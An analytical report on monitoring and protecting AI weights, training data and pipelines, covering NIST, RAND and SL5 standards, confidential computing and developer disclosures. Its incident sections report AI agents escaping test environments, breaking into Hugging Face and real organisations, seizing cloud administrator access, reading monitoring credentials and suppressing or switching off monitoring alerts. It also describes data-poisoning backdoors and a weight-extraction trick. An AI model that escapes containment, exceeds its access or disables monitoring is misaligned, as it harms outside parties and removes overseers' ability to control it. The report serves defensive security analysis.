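Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue the command, so a separate program can block it or ask a person to approve it. This works less well if the harmful output looks like normal work, such as a program with a subtle security flaw. Nobody knows whether poisoned web text can plant that kind of behaviour as durably as it can plant a fixed command. If it can, a model could have matching hashes, complete records and an exact replay, pass every test its developer runs, and still contain the backdoor.

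## Applying military and infrastructure methods to AI clusters

Monitoring methods from industrial plants and classified networks suit some parts of an AI cluster much better than others. The cluster's processors exchange the same kinds of data for weeks, but the people who use it change their code every day.

### Where to put a monitor

In their NIST draft, Guo and Tomlinson build on earlier guidance for scientific supercomputers and divide an AI data centre into four zones. The draft names some of the monitoring points in this table, such as the gateway, and the rest follow from what each zone does:

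| Zone | What it does | Where a monitor can sit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators (graphics processors and similar chips) train models and answer requests | Traffic counters on switches and network cards, and attestation when a server starts |
| Data storage | Holds training data, checkpoints and finished weights | The storage system's record of who read or wrote each item |
| Access | Connects the centre to users, administrators and outside data | The AI gateway for requests and answers, and the transfer node for large files |
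| Management | Schedules jobs, controls accounts and installs updates | The security operations centre, which collects logs from the other zones |

The access zone is the nearest equivalent to the edge of a classified network. Customers' requests pass through the AI gateway, which can count the tokens each user consumes, limit the rate and filter out sensitive information. Large files pass through a separate transfer node, where an outgoing transfer of a terabyte should be easy to spot. But a gateway can also sit inside the computing zone to serve AI agents that run there, and a monitor in the access zone would miss their requests.

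Storage is also fairly easy to monitor. Many AI data centres use object storage, which has no folders and supports only two basic operations, reading and writing items. A training job normally reads the newest checkpoint after a crash, so a request for a six-month-old checkpoint from an account with no job running would stand out. The storage log doesn't cover copies already in a server's memory or on its local disks.

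The draft offers only basic recommendations and doesn't specify what should trigger an alarm. NIST took comments on it until 25 September 2026, so the final version may differ.

### Traffic that bypasses the operating system

Office security relies heavily on software that runs on each computer and inspects what the operating system sends and receives. Servers in an AI cluster often exchange data through remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine's network card reads or writes another machine's memory directly. The operating system sets up the connection but doesn't handle each transfer, so this software can't inspect the data.

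There is also far too much traffic to copy. According to VentureBeat, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell processors can exchange 130 terabytes a second internally, and a rack of newer Rubin processors can exchange twice that. Recording one second of the Blackwell traffic would take as much space as all of V4-Pro's training text. If the processors encrypt their traffic, as the SL5 draft requires, a recording would be unreadable without the keys.

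Counting how much data moves between machines is much easier than recording the data itself. A training run sends similar amounts of data between the same machines at every step, so a switch could flag a server that starts sending data somewhere new. For detecting theft, these counts are most useful at the edge of the cluster, because weights are supposed to move between the processors inside it. They are a poor way to detect tampering, which can happen entirely inside the cluster without changing how much data moves.

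*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, proposes a way to check a cluster's work. The cluster's operator would keep the data that serves as evidence and give a verifier signed hashes of it. The verifier could later choose some of that data at random, and the operator would have to submit it to a secure environment for checking. The verifier would learn only the agreed result. This could reveal tampering without giving anyone a second copy of the data, but the operator would have to store the data for as long as the verifier might ask for it.

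### Faults that look like attacks

Guo and Tomlinson warn that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily, and sometimes hourly. A server that stops and restarts may have a faulty chip, or an intruder may have restarted it to load altered firmware. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster would have about 2,800 failures a year. If one were an attack and every failure triggered an alarm, all but one of those alarms would be false.

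The developer can refuse to let any restarted server rejoin the training run until its attestation report matches the approved software. The developer then doesn't have to guess which failures are suspicious, and each check delays only one machine. The check won't catch someone who uses the outage to remove a drive or attach a device, so repairs still need supervision.

Faster recovery may also help the monitor. Guo and Tomlinson describe dynamic replay, in which the remaining machines recompute only the work that a fault destroyed, without reloading a checkpoint. The technique is meant to save time, but it also reduces legitimate checkpoint reads, which makes a thief's reads easier to notice.

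### Controllers that outrank the server

An intruder who takes over a server's management controller can defeat any monitor that runs on the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found controllers leaking passwords, accepting remote commands through insecure interfaces and giving attackers a way into the main server.

These controllers communicate with the management zone over a separate network. That network should carry only a few kinds of command from a few machines, so the baseline method from industrial plants suits it well. For example, a firmware update at 3 a.m. from a computer that has never sent one should raise an alarm.

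The controllers also report temperature and power use, which could expose hidden activity. If the scheduler lists a server as idle while it draws full power, somebody may be running an unrecorded job. But an intruder who has taken over the controller can falsify its readings, as Stuxnet did with the centrifuges. A separate power meter on the rack would be more reliable.

### Researchers who need the weights

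Researchers need frequent access to the weights, and their work is hard to reduce to a few approved actions. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this will probably become less common. RAND (2024) warns that popular tools for debugging models and studying their internal workings need full access to the weights.

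RAND's SL3 benchmark gives developers three ways to let people work on a model without handing them a copy:

- Reviewed functions that return only limited results, such as the model's answers. The reviewers have to consider repeated use, because someone could call a function that returns one weight until they had them all.
- A secure server that runs any code a researcher uploads but limits how much data comes out.
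- An isolated computer or network where engineers can work freely but can't bring in or take out electronic devices.

RAND's example figures for the secure server are inconsistent. It suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year, which is under 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests allowing each researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. Under that monthly allowance, one dishonest researcher would need more than 80 years to take the whole model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. The developer should cap total output as well as each researcher's.

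RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code through the output-limited server, 50 use the isolated network and 20 make copies of the weights. Some of its experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Separating research teams has similar drawbacks, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect "major organizational trade-offs" at the two highest levels of their scale for protecting research insights.

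### RAND's monitoring measures by level

At SL2, RAND already asks for logs that nobody can edit and regular searches for stray copies of the weights. The higher levels add these measures:

| Level | What RAND adds |
|---|---|
| SL3 | Staff check samples of sensitive interactions. Software looks for unusual traffic and blocks suspicious queries. Staff look for signs of compromise and compare security software with a protected "gold image". |
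| SL4 | Changes to the code that gives access to the weights wait for review, for example 24 hours. Hardware stops anyone from editing the logs. Any communication that doesn't match a known use raises an alarm. |
| SL5 | RAND adds nothing under "monitoring", but nobody may work on the system alone, and staff inspect devices on the isolated network frequently, for example weekly, for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables. |

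The biggest change is at SL4, where every communication has to fit one of a small number of known uses. An SL3 detector instead looks for behaviour that seems strange. The SL4 approach is close to how an industrial monitor works, and it should catch new attacks that use unfamiliar connections. It depends on the weight servers doing only a few things, and RAND acknowledges that a developer may not be able to apply it to the whole company.

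The 24-hour wait gives defenders time to respond. Without it, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a harmful change, approve it and install it overnight. The wait only helps if somebody reads the proposed changes.

RAND also wants SL4 developers to test their defences by attacking them. Software inside the protected area repeatedly tries to copy itself to an internet address, and people separately look for ways to get data out. These tests can expose gaps before a thief finds them, so they are better evidence that the defences work than a list of installed monitors. RAND recommends decoys with less confidence, noting that many experts believe they don't work.

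### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues set out more detailed requirements for the highest level, SL5. Version 0.1 adds AI-specific guidance to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, because the aim is to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

In the draft, a developer keeps its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Smaller "weight enclaves" inside that network hold the most capable models and every system that needs direct access to their weights. Training, inference and research on a model's internal workings all happen in the enclaves. Most of the measures have military or NIST precedents:

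| Measure | What the draft requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Weight enclaves | Isolated systems, each inside one secure building | NIST controls for separating systems, and ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules for secure rooms |
| Limited outbound bandwidth | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave an enclave | NIST's control against exfiltration, to which the draft adds the physical cap |
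| Signed code only | Testing and a digital signature before any program runs in an enclave | NIST controls for approved software and code authentication |
| Screening of incoming data | A separate staging area for all outside data | NIST's information-flow controls, which military guards also apply |
| Vetting | Background checks that become stricter over five levels | Government security clearances |
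| Two-person access | Two authorised people in the secure area, and two approvals for sensitive actions | The military two-person rule and NIST's dual authorisation |
| Double encryption between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers | NSA's "Rule of Two" |

The bandwidth cap is meant to work even if every detector fails, but it requires the model to be much larger than the data that has to leave. To save bandwidth, the developer could remove a model's reasoning text from its answers before they cross the boundary. It could also have the secret model only plan an experiment and have a less capable model outside the enclave run it. Thiergart and colleagues leave the size of the cap open.

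The draft bans interactive programming inside the enclaves, so an engineer who wanted to print one extra number during a training run would have to get the new code tested and signed. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves would go in confined environments outside the enclaves, where code doesn't need full human review.

The summary of the screening rules calls for human review of all outside data, but the detailed controls require people to review only the items that the software flags, or a sample of those flagged items. This is far more practical for a full training set, but no one reviews poisoned data that the software misses. The developer would also record which version of the detector checked each item, so that it could repeat the check when a better version appeared.

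The rules for secure rooms give guards five minutes to respond to an alarm if sensitive material is in the open and 15 if it is in locked containers, but CIP-015 sets no deadline for evaluating an anomaly on the power grid. Spies can recover information from the radio signals that equipment gives off, so the draft also requires shielded racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might learn to send messages through such signals.

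### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough. They model their questionnaire on the SF-86, the US government's security clearance form, but a company can use only private sources it may lawfully consult. Workplace monitoring may also conflict with privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois. They ask whether the government needs to help, for example through classified contracts or new legal powers.

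Detecting poisoned data is another open question, and the draft requires developers to invest in research on it.

The hardest design question is how to train across several sites. The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves in different buildings, because a state might break into a long-distance link even if it is encrypted. Any transfer above the bandwidth cap must go on an encrypted drive. Guo and Tomlinson describe the opposite approach at Microsoft, which links data centres with dedicated optical fibre so they can train one model almost in real time.

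A courier can carry a lot of data, but not often. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites exchange results after each one, they make 8,640 exchanges a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites doing reinforcement learning might exchange results on physical drives once a day, though they call this speculative. Each site would train its own copy of the model for a day, the copies would diverge, and the final model might be worse. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence that long-distance links can be made safe, or for ways to train without them.

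The draft lists requirements but doesn't report tests of the complete system. The SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, includes working prototypes among the group's planned deliverables. The group says that current practice at leading developers falls short of SL5 and will probably still fall short when AI can automate AI research.

### RAND's secure inference centres

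A data centre that only runs finished models is easier to secure than one that trains them, because its software can stay almost fixed. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) proposes such a centre for SL5. The design divides the system into strict partitions, connects them through formally verified protocols, and uses data diodes to make some links one-way.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys a rule. A test might show that a protocol rejected 10,000 malformed messages, while a proof can cover every possible message. The proof holds only if its assumptions are true, such as that the chip behaves as described. Simple designs are much easier to verify, which is one reason RAND wants components with as few features as possible.

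Data diodes alone can't protect an inference centre, because the centre has to send answers out and a compromised server could send weights through the same link. The partitions therefore have to keep the weights away from that link and let only a small, verified component pass answers to it.

RAND's new report says developers can build these centres today with proven technologies, although RAND considered SL5 impossible in 2024. The complete centre is still a proposal, since RAND calls for detailed design and prototyping, and parts that work separately may not work together. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make such a centre unsuitable for most services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

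RAND staff have also applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a planning method from safety engineering, to an AI data centre under attack by a state (Comer and Young, 2026, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*). An STPA team lists the losses it wants to prevent, then looks for commands and missing feedback that could cause them. Comer and Young say this settled some arguments about security by taking users' needs into account. They also found that they needed subject-matter experts to refine the results accurately and a facilitator to adapt the method. STPA can help engineers decide what to build, but it can't show that the finished centre is secure.

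### Confidential computing on accelerators

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next big step for protecting weights, although in 2024 they didn't think it was ready for production. It aims to keep the weights hidden even from someone who controls the server. A typical system works like this:

1. The developer stores the weights in encrypted form.
2. Once the server passes remote attestation, a separate key service releases the decryption key.
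3. The accelerator decrypts the weights in protected memory, which the server's operating system can't read.
4. The approved software answers requests and sends out only the answers.

This could help when several organisations share a machine. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to protect their data, the developer its weights, and the data centre operator its equipment. In their paper on confidential inference, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also treat protecting users' data and protecting the model as separate aims.

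Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) explains that the weights are unencrypted inside the protected area, so a flaw in the approved software could still leak them. RAND therefore also requires that the weights' encryption key never leave the protected area, that only code signed and audited in advance be allowed there, and that the hardware resist physical attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues find current chips inadequate. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who defeats that processor's protection may be able to reach the weights. They want an accelerator that can block access on its own. They also note that manufacturers don't design their products to stop physical attacks.

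Approved operations can also leak weights in combination. Multiplying a table of weights by a list of numbers is a normal part of running a model. But if the list has a one in the first position and zeros everywhere else, the result is the first column of weights. An attacker who could choose the inputs and read the results could repeat this for every column.

One possible remedy the draft mentions is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that checks that operations run in an approved order and doesn't rely on the main processor. Another is for developers to combine many small operations into larger ones and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or together. That would avoid waiting for new chips but might make the software more complex.

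The slowdown from confidential computing depends largely on how much data crosses the protected boundary, because the hardware has to encrypt that data on one side and decrypt it on the other. A server that loads a model once and then exchanges only text should lose little speed. Training should lose more because the processors exchange results at every step, and so should inference on a model split across many processors. Neither Thiergart and colleagues nor Guo and Tomlinson give a measured slowdown. A developer should measure it on its own cluster before committing to a long run, since a 5% loss would add about $5 million to a $100 million run.

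Confidential computing is already in use outside AI. VentureBeat cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, in which 18% of organisations used it in production and 57% were piloting it. The figures don't show how many of these organisations use it to protect model weights.

Research in 2025 and 2026 showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat some of the protections in current confidential computing products, including attestation. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder, but it doesn't replace guards, locked rooms and inspections. A developer that uses it in rented space still has to trust the landlord.

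### Which methods transfer

Developers can use some of these methods now, but others depend on new chips, new research or a slower way of working:

| Method | Does it transfer? | What has to change, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures for stored files | Directly | Large files need parallel hashing |
| Attestation when a server restarts | Directly | It has to cover firmware and accelerators as well as the operating system |
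| Logs on a separate one-way network | Directly | Someone has to read the alerts |
| Two-person approval, guarded rooms and device searches | Directly | Researchers lose some speed and convenience |
| Baselines of normal network traffic | With changes | Monitors count traffic between accelerators and inspect content only at the edges |
| Monitoring of individual users | With changes | Research work varies, and privacy laws may limit monitoring |
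| Security vetting | With changes | Companies lack the government's sources and powers |
| Data diodes and verified protocols | With changes | They suit fixed inference systems, and RAND's full design needs a prototype |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | With changes | Developers have to set the cap and move data-heavy work inside the boundary |
| Confidential computing | With changes | Current products need physical protection around them |
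| Guards that screen incoming training data | Not yet | Nobody can reliably detect careful poisoning |
| Full inspection of traffic between accelerators | Not yet | There is too much traffic, and encryption hides its content |
| Isolated enclaves that train one model across several sites | Not yet | Drives are too slow for normal training, and the safety of long-distance links is uncertain |

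## Is monitoring neglected for AI assets?

People who work on AI security often say that the monitoring of weights and training pipelines is neglected. Whether they are right depends on what they compare it with, and there are at least three possibilities:

| Developers put in less effort than... | What would settle it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| they put into availability | Budgets, staff numbers and response times for each kind of work | Indirect signs |
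| others put into comparable secrets | Ratings of AI developers, chip designers and defence contractors by one method | Informal estimates for AI developers, and individual cases elsewhere |
| the risk warrants | The chance and cost of theft or tampering, with and without more monitoring | An economic argument that developers will spend too little |

A developer could do well on the first two comparisons and still fail the third if a stolen or sabotaged model is dangerous enough.

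### Why a developer might spend too little

Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces won't produce enough security, because a developer bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or alters its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't.

Suppose better monitoring costs *C* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft by *r*. If a theft would cost the developer *D* and society as a whole *S*, the monitoring pays for the developer when *rD* > *C* and for society when *rS* > *C*. The developer will therefore turn down some worthwhile monitoring, namely whatever satisfies

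*rD* < *C* < *rS*

If *r* is 2 percentage points, *D* is $100 million and *S* is $1 billion, the monitoring is worth $2 million a year to the developer and $20 million to society. The developer would reject it at a price of $10 million. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

The gap between private and social harm is probably wider for tampering than for theft. A developer has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights from competitors. But Nevo points out that if a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

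*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the American think tank IAPS, draws on 21 experts and makes a similar economic argument. IAPS lists three neglected kinds of attack: stealing weights, reading secrets from the signals that hardware gives off, and tampering with equipment before installation. It wants governments to fund research on defences against all three.

This reasoning applies to almost any company that holds data whose loss would hurt other people. Equifax had much less reason to protect strangers' birth dates than an AI developer has to protect its main product. The economic argument is a good reason to expect some underspending, but it isn't enough to determine how much companies underspend or whether AI developers underspend more than others.

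### Standards written for other systems

Security teams usually start from a published standard when deciding what to monitor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used standards, including NIST SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 audit scheme, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models.

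The foundation, a think tank, found that none of the main standards was designed for AI training, although many of their controls still work there. It identified several gaps that affect monitoring:

- The standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data.
- Security teams have no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the manipulation of a checkpoint.
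- Standards assume inspection points that don't exist in the network between accelerators.
- They don't cover checkpoints well enough.
- Deciding how to contain an attack is harder when stopping a run wastes expensive computing time.

The missing inspection points are mostly a technical problem. The missing definitions are better evidence of neglect because writing them would take very little effort. Without them, an auditor could confirm that a company logs all access to its critical data and not notice that its list of critical data omits checkpoints.

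The foundation recommends adapting NIST's high-impact baseline to AI clusters. It also wants developers to prepare response plans for stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints, and to allow for intruders who stay hidden for a long time.

NIST has a project that could do much of this. It plans a series of overlays for AI, which are sets of SP 800-53 controls adjusted for particular kinds of systems. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to release a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline instead. NIST (2026) then promised drafts of the first two volumes by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and final versions of the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

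On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project to comply with an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was updated that day but still lists the January outline as the newest draft, so the project seems to have missed the June target.

The order of work also matters, because the first overlay is for organisations that use predictive AI and the one for AI developers is fourth of five. The first overlay's two examples are scheduling machine repairs and screening job applicants. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the developer overlay as a mapping from SP 800-53 to the model files and practices that earlier NIST guidance marked as important for security.

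In the January outline, NIST assumes that the AI systems have a moderate impact rating and that their owners already use the matching baseline. A moderate rating is reasonable for a repair schedule but too low for unreleased weights, which rate high for confidentiality and integrity under FIPS 199. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may change it.

The controls under consideration are encouraging, as they include preventing exfiltration, analysing system activity in real time, responding automatically to integrity violations and recording provenance. NIST's existing baselines include protection against denial of service at every level, but none includes the specific control for preventing exfiltration. This is only weak evidence that standard practice favours availability, since the moderate and high baselines also include controls for encryption and for blocking network connections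 by default.

### What developers disclose

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models and gave one of the more detailed accounts of how a developer protects its weights. It limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights, required two people to authorise access to them, and let staff computers run only approved software. The controls weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

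In system cards from the same year, OpenAI described egress controls, an insider-risk programme and tools to detect weight theft. It didn't publish the size of any egress limit or any test results.

Google DeepMind based its security targets on RAND's scale. In 2025 it planned only security level 2 (SL2) for models that could substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties, a choice Nevo criticized. Google has been more open about pipeline integrity, since SLSA build records grew out of its own system for checking that software came from reviewed code.

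Meta and xAI disclosed less. In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to restrict high-risk models to a core research team and protect them against hacking and exfiltration. xAI said in its framework that its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

All these statements date from 2025, so they may not reflect current defences. They are mostly about theft, and the companies explained much less about how they would notice an altered dataset or checkpoint. They gave no figures for how quickly they detect theft or tampering, though several of them publish the uptime of their services and a record of each outage.

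Outside estimates are also based on little evidence. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought the most advanced might have a few SL4 measures, while some were much further behind. She has discussed security with many of the companies, but this is one person's informal judgement, and it is now well over a year old.

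If she was right, most leading developers couldn't reliably stop an organised criminal group or an insider in 2025. Classified networks should do better because they vet and monitor their users, but Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all took secrets from them. In the second comparison in the opening table, AI developers therefore probably have weaker security measures, but there isn't enough evidence to compare results.

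### How long developers took to notice

Detection delays are better evidence than promises. These are the main public cases in which someone or something inside an AI developer took data or reached systems without permission:

| Case | First known unauthorised access | When the developer recognised it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google employee Linwei Ding | May 2022 | December 2023 | About 19 months |
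| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | By 30 July 2026 | Up to four months |
| OpenAI models on Australian government websites | June 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI models at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Nine days |

These cases show how well developers notice a person or program that misuses legitimate access, although none of them was a theft of weights. The Google case involved trade secrets, and in the 2026 cases the developers' own AI agents got into outside systems during training or testing.

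Ding was a software engineer who uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and computing systems to a personal account for about a year. According to the indictment, Google noticed some later uploads in early December 2023 and asked him about them. He said he wanted a record of his work and promised to delete the files. Google searched his network history only after it learned, at the end of the month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. It then found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

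As with Snowden, someone asked the right question but accepted a plausible answer. Google also had the records it needed to catch him, but didn't examine them until it had another reason to suspect him.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The sequence in this table comes from OpenAI's technical report, with some details from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026):

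| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of this around that time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network | Staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use crashed a shared software server | Staff investigated, found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, and took it offline |
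| 7–8 July | Agents got out to the internet again | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations and didn't notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Still nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity, and staff investigated |
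| 20 July | | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began to contain them |

The alarm came quickly, the day after the agents took over the software server on 26 June. But the response failed, as it did in Teixeira's unit. The people who saw the early signs didn't get the information to someone who understood what it meant. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know in early July how significant the agents' communication with one another was.

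After the evaluations restarted, detection failed too. Eleven days passed between the second escape on 8 July and the alarm on 19 July. By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's responses in late June and early July fit the claim that availability gets more attention. An alarm about a possible intrusion didn't stop the evaluation, but a crashed server led to a shutdown within a day. But this is one example, and OpenAI might have reacted just as strongly in June if its staff had already had the evidence of administrator control that they found after the crash.

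The incident is stronger evidence of uneven monitoring within the company. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It had left them off to measure what the models could do without them. That is a sensible test, but it calls for closer monitoring of the surrounding network, which OpenAI didn't have.

Eleven days is shorter than the 14-day median dwell time Mandiant reported for intrusions in 2025, so OpenAI wasn't unusually slow compared with ordinary companies. But that would still be far too slow to protect weights, because an intruder could copy a terabyte unnoticed in 11 days at about 8.4 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections.

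No public evidence shows that the systems holding OpenAI's weights were as poorly monitored as its test environment. OpenAI's tools raised an alarm on 19 July, the same day the agents gained administrator access to its cloud. However, the agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors used by one of OpenAI's security monitoring tools, according to Axios. An intruder who controls those sensors could make later theft or tampering harder to detect.

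Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, datasets or software. Many developers build on files from Hugging Face, so a saboteur with similar access could have compromised other companies' pipelines.

### Other cases in 2026

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The delay in the earlier table is a maximum, because Anthropic may have known before the announcement. Meta also said that its models hacked real systems in testing.

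The Australian case comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the complaint describes OpenAI models accessing non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The article doesn't report when OpenAI noticed.

The complaint also says OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed attacks. They could mean that OpenAI's controls often failed, or that it has become better at finding failures and more willing to count them. Nobody can tell whether 80 is a lot until other developers publish comparable figures.

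Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports another allegation from the suit. Bonta says OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If so, some of the sensors depended on systems the agents could change. Storing logs on a separate machine, as Mandiant recommends against human intruders, would help against such agents too.

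### What the law requires

Until recently, most AI developers had no duty to report a security breach. IAPS gives the example of a 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, which the company didn't report to the authorities because it thought the attacker was acting alone. The public learned of it more than a year later from a newspaper.

Three newer sets of rules cover at least part of the problem:

| Rules | Security of weights | Integrity | Reporting |
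|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Developers control and monitor access to unreleased weights, encrypt them and harden the interfaces that use them | Developers check training data for signs of tampering | Within five days for a serious breach, including theft of weights |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Large developers publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights | The plan must cover unauthorised changes to those weights | Within 15 days, but for weights only if the breach causes death or injury |
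| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Within 72 hours |

The European code is the most specific. This voluntary code gives developers a way to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity, which covers the most capable models and the buildings and machines that run them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the chapter that covers security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to comply with the Act if it offers such a model in Europe.

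California's law leaves more to the developer, who writes the plan and must then follow it. The developer has to report a theft as a critical safety incident only if it causes injury, which is a serious gap. Someone who copied a leading model and quietly used it to catch up with the developer would probably hurt nobody.

None of the three sets a deadline for detecting theft or tampering. The reporting deadlines start once the developer knows about an incident, so a company that monitors less has fewer incidents to report. CIP-015 has a similar gap, so the problem isn't unique to AI. A rule that required regular simulated attacks by outside testers, and counted how many the developer detected, would reward good monitoring.

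Older laws may fill some of the gap. Bonta's suit rests on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports his allegation that OpenAI failed to adequately secure and monitor its testing. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta wins, poor monitoring of internal tests could become expensive for every developer in the state, which would narrow the gap between *D* and *S* in the earlier formula.

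### The case against calling it neglect

Developers may keep good defences secret, because publishing the size of an egress limit or the location of decoys would help thieves. A vague public statement is therefore weak evidence of a weak defence. In one small example of a control that worked, OpenAI reports that its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July, although the agent later found a way around them.

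The need for secrecy justifies withholding details of how monitoring works more than it justifies withholding test results. A company could report, for example, that outside testers tried 20 times to steal a dummy model file, that its staff stopped 17 attempts, and that the median time to detection was 40 minutes. Attackers would learn very little from that. As long as no developer publishes such figures, investors, governments and other outsiders can't distinguish excellent monitoring from poor monitoring.

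Attention to the subject has also grown quickly. In December 2025 NIST (2025) released a preliminary guide to applying its main cybersecurity framework to AI, and Guo and Tomlinson's draft on AI data centres followed in July 2026. The SL5 draft standard, RAND's two reports and both papers on checking a model's answers for stolen weights also appeared within about a year. IAPS's complaint that AI data centres have no security standard of their own is therefore less true than it was, though the new standards are still drafts.

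More research on protecting AI systems doesn't necessarily lead to more monitoring. In May 2026, after two years of public reports on the subject, OpenAI's agents were using its software server as a message board. Ordinary safeguards were missing, since many research jobs shared the same login for the server and nobody with enough authority connected the early warnings. OpenAI stopped giving new jobs that login in July, after the server crashed.

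Strict security also reduces employees' privacy and slows their work. Thiergart said that compartmentalisation as strict as that in most American government programmes would be prohibitively expensive for AI companies. If such rules slowed research by 5%, a developer would lose about 18 days of progress a year, a significant loss in an industry where leads are a few months long. RAND warns in a study of policy options that overly strict requirements could also shut out small firms.

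After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI imposed stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity" (OpenAI, 2026), so it thought slower research was worth accepting once it had seen the harm. That judgment partly reflects hindsight, and some controls would have been wasteful in a year without an incident. But removing a shared login and investigating a real alarm for longer would have taken little effort even in such a year.

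### Weights, training data and pipelines

"Neglected" is too strong a word for weights, which get more attention from developers, researchers and lawmakers than any other AI asset. At least two developers have described egress controls meant to protect them. There is no good evidence that less effort goes into protecting weights than into availability. If Thiergart's estimate was roughly right, developers probably do less to protect weights than governments do to protect classified files. Current monitoring is also probably less than the risk from a capable state warrants, because even the people designing SL5 don't think anyone has reached it. The public evidence doesn't show whether monitoring matches the risk from ordinary criminals.

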